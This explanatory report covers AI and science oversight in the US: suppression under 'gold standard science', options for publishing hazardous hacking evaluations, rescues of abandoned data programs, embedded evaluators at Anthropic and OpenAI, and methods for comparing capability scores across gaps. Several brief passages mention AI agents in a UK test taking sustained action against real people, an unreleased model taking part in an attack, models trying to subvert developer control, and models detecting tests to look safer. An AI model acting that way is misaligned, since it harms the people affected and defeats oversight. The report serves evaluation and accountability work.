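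### What officials have done with "gold standard science"

Trump gave such objections a broader basis in May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. He told agencies to make their science reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and subject to peer review. Most scientists would agree with these standards, but Trump left enforcement to officials chosen by agency heads, so a political appointee can decide that a finding doesn't meet them.

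*A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) collects examples of how agencies had used the order. Gehrke and Pacenza work for a group that campaigns to preserve environmental data, and they chose cases that support their criticism, but several are easy to check. In June 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration closed its climate website and redirected visitors with a banner citing the order, without identifying any finding that violated the standard. The CDC's page on autism had stated that vaccines do not cause it. Since November 2025 the page has described that statement as "not an evidence-based claim", because studies have not ruled out every possible link. By that reasoning an agency could reject almost any negative finding.

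The Environmental Protection Agency also cited the standard when it dissolved its main research office in February 2026. The replacement has roughly 1,200 fewer employees and is part of the administrator's office, a change that Graham (2026) also reported in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*. An agency memo requires its research projects to have the support of "appropriate political leadership".

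The Commerce Department has since weakened its scientific integrity policy. The January 2025 version barred officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. A revision dated 19 August 2026 dropped that language, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The day before, the department's Census Bureau had posted an unsigned report on voting by noncitizens. Former director Robert Santos, a Biden nominee, said the bureau's career experts had played no part in it.

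The policy covers every agency in the department, including CAISI. The old version had not prevented the June halt, which officials justified on security grounds, and Trump's 2025 order had already told agencies to set aside integrity policies written under Biden. But staff who believe someone is suppressing a result for political reasons have now lost the clearest departmental rule they could have cited.

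### Five ways to publish a dangerous result

A report on a model's hacking skills might help someone commit a crime, which economic statistics and vaccine studies rarely do. Suppose a government testing body finishes such a report on 1 March. In the tests, a new model with its safeguards off took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, while the best earlier model succeeded once. The new model used a flaw in a common file-transfer program that the program's maker doesn't know about. The report also contains the instructions and software tools the testers gave the model, which succeeded only twice without them.

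Hospitals and legislators need the scores because the scores show that the danger has grown. An attacker would gain most from the flaw and the tools. The table shows what each of five arrangements would make public.

| Arrangement | Public in March | Public later |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a classified annex | Both models' scores and the test conditions | Nothing more, unless officials declassify the annex |
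| Delay until repair, for at most 90 days | Nothing | The full report by 30 May, except perhaps the tools |
| Scores without methods | Six of ten, and one of ten | Nothing more |
| Register of withheld reports | That a report on hacking was finished on 1 March and withheld for security | A decision on release at a set review date |
| Outside reviewer | Whatever the reviewer finds safe, if officials accept the advice | The reviewer's opinion, if officials reject it |

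**A public summary with a classified annex** gives most readers what they need quickly. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a report on Chinese open-weight models in this form. The public part repeats a NIST finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks. Officials evidently consider some statements about a model's hacking ability safe enough to publish.

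The weakness is that the same officials decide what goes in the annex, so they can move embarrassing paragraphs there along with dangerous ones. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't challenge a paragraph they don't know about. Most people who run hospital networks also lack the security clearance to read the annex. In the example, the testers would have to warn the maker of the file-transfer program separately.

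**Delaying publication of a flaw until someone fixes it** is normal in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Without a deadline, the maker could delay publication indefinitely and would have less reason to hurry.

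The testers should publish the model's scores at once and delay only the details of the flaw it found. The model can still find other flaws after that one is repaired, so holding back the whole report would hide a danger that outlasts the repair. It would also give defenders less time to prepare. If the best open-weight models still lagged the frontier by the four months that UK AISI measured on its hacking tasks, a three-month delay would leave defenders one month to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar skills.

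**Publishing scores without methods** keeps the tools secret and the test questions out of future models' training data. But a score of six successes out of ten means little to readers who don't know whether the safeguards were on, how long the model had, or whether anyone was defending the network. These conditions give an attacker little help, so testers can usually publish them. UK AISI publishes them in its reports, including those on American models.

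In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed papers from two laboratories that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Nobody had a workable system for giving those details to the researchers and health officials who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. If AI testers leave their methods out of a published report, they need to decide beforehand who may see them.

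**A public register of withheld reports** would list each report's subject, completion date, reason for being withheld, deciding official and next review date. Federal inspectors general must already describe to Congress any audits they have completed but not disclosed. In 2025, Project Zero began announcing which product a flaw affects and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires, without giving technical details. It does this within about a week of reporting the flaw.

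Defenders would learn almost nothing from a register about how to protect themselves. It would mainly help Congress and reporters see how much an administration was withholding. If a register had existed last summer, they would have known how many reports the halt at CAISI affected. A developer might object to an entry that reveals an unreleased model, but the testers could use a code number until the model's release.

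**An outside reviewer** with a security clearance would read each withheld report and judge whether the reason for withholding it is sound. Only this one of the five arrangements directly tests officials' claims of danger. In the example, the reviewer would probably agree to keep the flaw and the tools secret but object to withholding the scores.

The US government has a partial model in the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears appeals from people whose requests to declassify a document have failed. It has released most of the documents it has decided on, at least in part. But its members come from the security agencies and other parts of the executive branch, and its cases can take years. A reviewer for AI monitoring reports would need a deadline of perhaps two weeks. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss a reviewer who had the power to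 order publication. A reviewer who reported to Congress and could only publish an opinion would have less formal power but might be easier to protect from dismissal.

A testing body could combine all five. In the example, it would publish the scores and test conditions in March, tell the software maker about the flaw immediately, and describe the flaw publicly after the repair or on 30 May. It would put the tools in a classified annex and list the annex in the register, and the reviewer would check that the annex contained nothing else. The testing body should also publish the register on a fixed day each month. An administration could still order it to withhold every report, but readers would see the entries accumulate. If officials stopped the register too, readers could tell when from the missed publication date.

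## Rescue by outside organisations

An administration that stops its own testers from publishing can't stop a foundation or university from doing similar work. Outside organisations have taken over abandoned government programs several times in the past twenty years. Each had to obtain the old data, the methods, people who knew how to apply them, money, legal access to new data, and the public's trust. Old data is usually the easiest to get, because copying it costs little. Legal access to new data is the hardest, because sometimes only a government can grant it.

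### A disaster database that moved with its scientist

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a public list of every American weather disaster since 1980 that cost at least $1 billion in today's money. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Adam Smith, the climatologist who ran the list, left in April 2025 after facing pressure to stop the work. NOAA stopped updating the list in May.

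Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, hired Smith and relaunched the database on 22 October 2025, a little over five months later. It restored the full archive, added figures through June 2025 and kept the peer-reviewed methods. The database is still running. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* had counted 453 events by September 2026, costing more than $3.2 trillion in total.

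Smith's move solved the staffing problem and most of the methods problem, but he could not bring every data source with him. According to Good Morning America, NOAA had combined public and private data, some of which organisations outside government could not get. Even an unchanged method can give different totals if an input is missing. Even before the move, in 2024, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had criticized NOAA for disclosing too little for others to reproduce its totals.

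### Health surveys that a foundation partly saved

Since 1984 the US Agency for International Development had paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which are household surveys of births, deaths, illness and living conditions in poorer countries. By 2025 the program had supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Countries typically ran a survey about every five years. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* notes that the results also served as an independent check on official records.

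The US government terminated the Demographic and Health Surveys program on 24 February 2025. It cancelled a five-year, $236.8 million contract with ICF, which also supplied staff for the National Climate Assessment, and more than two dozen active surveys stopped (both figures are from Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). Brookings counted 18 countries whose latest survey round was disrupted.

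In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF a three-year emergency grant, after the DHS Program had gone about five months without a main funder. According to the program, the grant mainly pays for keeping the website running, keeping data and tools free, and finishing some of the surveys. Other donors and the countries themselves are paying to complete more of them. New surveys have begun in Nigeria and Kenya. The program was still running in May 2026, when PRB reported continuing gaps in its funding. The Gates grant runs out in 2028.

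The foundation could help because the main thing missing was money. ICF still had the methods and many of the experts, and national governments, not the United States, had always authorized the fieldwork. Some of the lost information may be recoverable. Interviewers ask women for the dates of all their children's births and deaths, so a late survey can still estimate child mortality in the missing years. But it can't show how many one-year-olds were vaccinated in 2025, because those children will be older by then.

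### Copies of federal climate work

Volunteers have rescued climate information mostly by copying it. Federal reports are free of copyright, so anyone may repost them. After the website holding the National Climate Assessments went offline in mid-2025, readers could still find the reports in web archives. Former staff of NOAA's closed climate website also reposted the latest assessment on their own site, Climate.us. Harvard Law School's library had already copied more than 311,000 datasets listed on the government's main data portal. When the Environmental Protection Agency removed a pollution map, a coalition rebuilt it within days.

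These copies saved the old data with almost no interruption. But copies go out of date, and a volunteer group can't continue a data series without new measurements. It also needs to know what has changed on the remaining sites. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, where Gehrke and Pacenza work, compares federal web pages over time and had documented more than 1,000 cases of suppressed information by June 2026.

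Two scientific societies tried to continue the research itself. In May 2025, days after the administration dismissed the people writing the next national climate assessment, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited papers for a joint collection in their journals. They said the collection would not replace the assessment. It gives researchers a place to publish, but separate papers don't give Congress or the public one agreed judgment. The collection also has no official standing, so no federal agency has to respond to it.

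### A lake station that needed the government's help to leave it

Scientists at the Experimental Lakes Area, a research station in northwestern Ontario, pollute or otherwise alter whole lakes to study the effects. Experiments there helped show that phosphorus causes algal blooms and that acid rain starves fish by killing what they eat. In May 2012 Canada's federal government announced that it would stop running the station, which cost it about C$2 million a year. It stopped at the end of March 2013.

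Ontario's premier, Kathleen Wynne, promised provincial money in April 2013. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, based in Winnipeg, took over the station on 1 April 2014 with up to C$2 million a year from Ontario and smaller sums from Manitoba and the federal government. The institute still runs it. Reduced sampling in 2013 continued the long-term record of the lakes, but some federal scientists moved to other work, and researchers had to postpone an experiment on silver nanoparticles.

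The institute could not have done this against the federal government's wishes. Canadian fisheries law forbids putting harmful substances into waters with fish, so the government had to write a regulation permitting the experiments. The parties also had to settle who would pay to restore a damaged lake, and the rescue took a year even with the government's cooperation.

### Argentina's two inflation rates

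In early 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and the published inflation rate soon fell well below the price rises shoppers were seeing. Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, began collecting prices every day from supermarket websites. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he found that inflation averaged about 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official figure averaged about 8%. His method gave results close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so it was unlikely to be the cause of the gap in Argentina.

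Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing their own inflation estimates. From 2011, opposition members of Congress used their parliamentary immunity to announce a monthly average of those estimates, so that no firm had to publish under its own name. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013. In June 2016, after a change of government, the statistics office published a credible new index. The outside Argentine indexes were no longer needed as a substitute for official data, but a company that grew out of Cavallo's project still sells inflation figures for many countries.

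Argentina is the only case here in which outsiders responded to distorted official statistics rather than a closed program. They could do so because shops have to show their prices to customers. Cavallo's data mostly covered food and other goods that supermarkets sold online, and left out much of what people spend on rent and services. The data were good enough to estimate headline inflation, but they could not replace the statistics office's household surveys.

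### What transfers and what doesn't

Outside organisations did best with material that was already public, such as supermarket prices and federal reports. Money and expertise were harder to replace but available. The disaster database came back quickly partly because one person knew how to run it. The CVE catalogue of software flaws might have been similar, since a foundation was ready to take it over, but the US government kept funding it.

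None of these rescuers had to force anyone to answer. If the Environmental Protection Agency ends its greenhouse gas reports, a nonprofit can estimate some emissions from satellite images, but it can't order a refinery to report its fuel use. When Canada's government made the long-form census voluntary, a university could not have run a compulsory one in its place. The law also often forbids officials to hand tax files and medical records to a private successor.

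The four main kinds of AI test differ in how easily outsiders could take them over. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. Outsiders can test a released closed model through the developer's paid service, although the developer may block accounts that look like attackers. Testing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, requires the developer's permission. Some tests for weapons risks need classified knowledge, which a nonprofit can't get without the government. If CAISI closed, outsiders could replace its evaluations of DeepSeek's open models within weeks, but probably not its work on unreleased American models.

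### What the nonprofit testers see

METR is the closest private equivalent to a government testing body. It tests AI agents and publishes reviews of companies' own risk reports. It relies on donations but refuses money from AI companies and from donors who work at frontier ones. It discloses that the companies give it large amounts of free model use. UK AISI is among its donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office, so British and EU public money helps fund an American organisation whose work their own monitors can use.

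METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. That is modest by the industry's standards, but two of these lines would need as much as CAISI's whole yearly appropriation. Donors can also stop giving, and they rarely promise money for ten years.

METR has sometimes had more access to AI models than customers have. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which the models reason before answering. The companies took part voluntarily, and the report could not cover xAI or the Chinese developers, which did not participate.

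Epoch AI relies more on open sources. It records benchmark scores, combines many of them into a single index, and estimates the computing power used to train major models. Where companies no longer disclose that figure, Epoch infers it from clues such as the size of a data center. Philanthropic grants pay for much of this work, but Epoch also does commissioned work. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch did not disclose this to the public, or to some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, until December 2024. It later said it should have been more open.

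The public depends on two collections for information about AI incidents. The AI Incident Database is now run by a small nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative and relies on grants, donations and unpaid work. Its editors and volunteers gather news reports, group them by event and describe each one. The OECD's monitor, which governments fund, uses software to find and sort news stories, so it covers far more events with less human checking.

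Neither database can include an incident that no reporter has written about, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police before Anthropic disclosed it. Newspapers also write more about AI when it is in fashion, so the number of recorded incidents can rise even if systems fail no more often. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure happen, but they are poor evidence of whether failures are becoming more or less common.

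### Assessors inside Anthropic

Testing a finished model from outside also misses what happens while a company is building it. The AI evaluation group Apollo Research pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of final models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose earlier in development. Risk also depends on things that testing the model alone doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors all its internal use of the model.

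In September 2026, after that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

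METR published its first large result from this access on 5 November. Its staff had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and had held about 15 interviews with employees (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

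METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had happened, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

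Inside access still revealed something the public would not otherwise have learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

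METR had also disagreed with Anthropic before METR staff began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of an earlier risk report but judged its evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts.

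| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
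| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In the principles it set out in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix a problem before the assessor reports it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable if the assessor finds a flaw that outsiders could exploit, but there is much less reason for a delay if the assessor finds that OpenAI's tests are poor.

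Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

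Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the people it sends. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce may report the refusal. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

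The ban on publishing about internal models is the most damaging of these terms. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and under this agreement Transluce could not have told the public what it learned about that model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain an assessment's limits as an essential part of Apollo's own deal. With this right, an assessor can let readers know that something is missing, but still needs OpenAI's agreement to describe a danger it knows of in an internal model.

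### Depending on a company or on a government

No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to give these assessors access. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire within months, and Transluce's plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027 is not yet settled. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Partly for this reason, Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

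Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Like those examiners, the evaluators work inside the company, but unlike a bank, the company can remove them. The threat of losing access may matter more than an actual expulsion, since an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften a conclusion. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against such softening so far, but METR still thought the overall risk was low in those cases. Nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator who told it to stop training a model.

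CAISI's recent history shows the risks of depending on a government. Officials stopped most of its reports with one instruction, without publishing a reason or a list of what they had withheld. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence but left the conclusions in place and let METR describe what was removed. The public can currently find out more about Anthropic's redactions than about what the administration has withheld.

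A company can silence an evaluator about itself but not about other developers. If Anthropic ended its agreement, METR could still work at OpenAI and test every model on the market. An order to CAISI, by contrast, covers all developers at once. This protection is limited because many of the arrangements rely on the same few people. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, who also advise the European AI Office and helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If METR ran out of money, assessments at both companies would suffer.

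Unlike nonprofits, governments can compel access by law. CAISI has never had that power, so it depends on both the companies and the administration, while METR depends mainly on the companies. For the next few years, embedded assessors will probably tell the public more about American frontier models than CAISI will, as long as the largest developers find it worthwhile to let them in.

A statute could oblige developers to admit qualified evaluators and forbid both the company and the government to block their conclusions. Deciding who qualifies would be the difficult part, because an administration that controlled the list of evaluators could remove a critic from it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

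## Keeping results comparable across a gap

When a monitoring program restarts under a nonprofit or a new administration, people will want to compare its first result with the last one before the interruption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had to make its results comparable across such a gap after the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

### The missing month of October 2025

BLS collects prices and rents during the month they describe. Its collectors did not resume work until 14 November, so it had almost no survey prices for October and issued no consumer price report for that month. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Labor Department also had no unemployment rate for the month, for the first time. The count of jobs was easier to recover, Erika McEntarfer, the dismissed commissioner, explained in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), because companies keep payroll records and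 can report October's figures later, while nobody can conduct the household survey behind the unemployment rate in retrospect.

For most goods and services, BLS carried September's prices forward into October. This did little lasting harm, because comparing November's actual prices with September's still gives the correct two-month change.

Rents caused more trouble. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel every six months. Each month it calculates how much one panel's rents have risen in six months, then takes the sixth root to get an average monthly rise. It had last surveyed the October panel in April, so it copied April's rents into October, as BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains. The calculated rise for October was therefore zero.

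The rent index had lost a month of growth, and it stayed too low all winter even though each later month's increase was right. *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (Bowman and Brown, 2026) estimated the error by filling in October's rents in several other ways. Depending on the method, published 12-month inflation from October to March was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points too low for rent and 0.28 to 0.61 points too low for owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The two make up about a third of the CPI, so overall inflation was probably 0.1 to 0.2 points too low.

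The November report put inflation at 2.7% over 12 months, according to Calculated Risk's *BLS: CPI Increased 0.2% Over 2 Months* (2025). Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.6%, the lowest since March 2021. The newsletter econjared cited the assumption of zero rent growth as one reason it was so low.

The index returned to its proper level in April 2026, when BLS surveyed the October panel again. BLS compared the new rents with the copied ones, which were really a year old, and took the sixth root as usual. If rents grow by a factor of r each month, they grow by r¹² in a year, and the sixth root of that is r². April's figure therefore included two months of growth, which made up for the growth missing from October. The published rent index rose 0.49% in April, after 0.16% in March.

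Annual rates will take longer to recover because the published levels for November 2025 to March 2026 are still too low. Unless BLS revises them, 12-month rent inflation will be overstated from November 2026 to March 2027 by about as much as it was understated a year earlier.

BLS could have used a more realistic estimate for October, but it worried that people would see a last-minute, untested method as manipulation, a reasonable fear so soon after Trump's accusations. It marked the gap in its tables with a dash and a footnote. People who needed an October number had to come up with their own. For seasonal adjustment, BLS itself used the geometric mean of September and November, while the Cleveland Fed used estimates from its own forecasting model. An AI monitor could avoid such improvisation by publishing a rule for missing periods in advance.

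### Linking an old series to a new one

Statisticians join two series by measuring with both the old and new methods on the same date. They divide the old method's result by the new method's, then multiply every later value in the new series by this ratio.

Suppose that in June an old index stands at 120 and its replacement at 80. The ratio of old to new is 1.5. If the new index reaches 88 in December, the linked value is 88 × 1.5 = 132, which is 10% above June.

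Now suppose the old index ended in June at 120 and the new one began in December at 88. If there was no growth in between, the right ratio is 120/88, or about 1.36. With 10% growth it is 1.5, and with 20% it is 1.64. The data fit all three equally well, so the office would have to assume the growth it wanted to measure, and any mistake would carry over into all later figures.

AI testers have an advantage here because they can link old and new results through a shared model instead of a shared date. Nobody can go back and collect October's rents, but a stored model does not change, so a new office can run a new test on it years later.

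One model is not enough to link an old test's results to a new one's. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new test software (METR, 2026). Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, but its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. If METR had linked the two series through that version of GPT-4 alone, it would have multiplied all the new results by about 2.4. GPT-5's horizon would then have been about 505 minutes on the old scale, compared with the 138 minutes METR had estimated with the old test.

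METR published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers could see the effect of changing the test. For the whole period since 2019, the estimated doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for the three earliest models. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. Progress appeared to speed up mainly because of that change in the test.

### How much growth a gap can hide

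If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) during a gap in testing of g months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 during a six-month gap and about 5.9 during a one-year gap. If the best model could manage one-hour tasks when testing stopped, the best model a year later could manage tasks of nearly six hours.

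The table applies the formula to four published doubling times. METR's figures are for software tasks and a 50% success rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| METR, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 2.0 | 4.2 | 17 |

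The formula assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the 4.7-month trend in April 2026, so the true factor for this year may be higher. Progress also comes with model releases, so how much a gap misses depends on how many major releases fall within it, and even a short gap can miss a lot.

The doubling time is uncertain. UK AISI found that leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means the length of tasks models can complete grows by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 in a year. Human experts were timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the institute relied on experts' guesses for the rest. A model that completes tasks six times as long is also not necessarily six times as dangerous, since the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

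These factors describe the growth that goes unseen during the gap. Testers who resume with the same test can still measure the total growth, but not when it happened. If they switch to a new test with nothing to link it to the old one, they may never find out how much growth they missed.

### Why AI tests are hard to keep comparable

Unlike a price index, a test has a maximum score. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at UK AISI's six longest hacking tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so the institute could not tell how far beyond that the model's abilities extended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

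UK AISI has since built harder tests, including a simulated network called Zero Energy. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run. This result shows a large jump but doesn't measure its size or rank the two Astra models. A program that stopped in the spring of 2026 and resumed in December with its old tasks might be able to report only that they had become too easy for the best models.

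Developers also withdraw closed models, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series. Testers can't go back and measure a withdrawn model, just as October's household survey couldn't be collected later. They can still test an open-weight model, much as people can still consult payroll records.

Test conditions change too. When METR moved from its own test software to Inspect, a free program from UK AISI, it tested five models on the same tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of the difference was noise, but GPT-4o and one other model did significantly better with the old software.

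Token budgets matter at least as much. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models work in, and models usually do better if testers let them use more. UK AISI limits each of its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that this understates what current models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. On its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens. A monitor needs one figure from a fixed budget to compare results over time, and another from a generous budget to show how dangerous current models are.

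Testers sometimes have to change test conditions for safety. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the start of October. By then it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. The agents had been using the internet as a real attacker would, so the same model might now score lower under the tighter controls. A well-funded program with a supportive government can therefore also have a break in its series of results.

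The last difficulty, which has no parallel in price statistics, is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A later model could then look safer than an earlier one only because it is better at detecting tests.

### Anchor tasks and reference models

An anchor task is one that testers keep unchanged from one version of a test to the next. Exam researchers use the same idea. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used questions from an earlier test as anchors to put students who had taken different exams on one scale.

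UK AISI used 70 older tasks in this way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It also checked the result with its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so the old tasks had not distorted the comparison.

Anchors should include some tasks that no current model can do, because easy tasks soon stop being informative. Testers also have to keep the anchors out of models' training data.

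Retesting old models provides a second link. Open-weight models are the best choice, since a monitor can store its own copies and run them again whenever it changes a test. They are less useful for the hardest tasks, because the best open models trail the closed ones by months, so a monitor should also ask developers to keep a few retired closed models available to testers. It also needs to keep a working copy of the test software, because a written description of a test leaves out details that affect scores, such as the exact prompt. CAISI found that one model's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer had supplied.

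### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Item response theory is a statistical method from exam research that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. CAISI uses its simplest version, in which the probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If θ is greater by 1, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if θ is greater by 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a table of successes and failures. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, because the method accounts for how hard each model's tasks were.

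CAISI used this method to compare American and Chinese models in its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, each give or take 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

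CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included non-public tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the method again. It is dated 8 July, a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing such findings, so the halt evidently allowed at least one more CAISI report on a Chinese model. The assessment kept older benchmarks in the calculation, which helps connect old models with new ones. But it used 15 benchmarks this time, so readers should compare models within one report rather than take one score from each.

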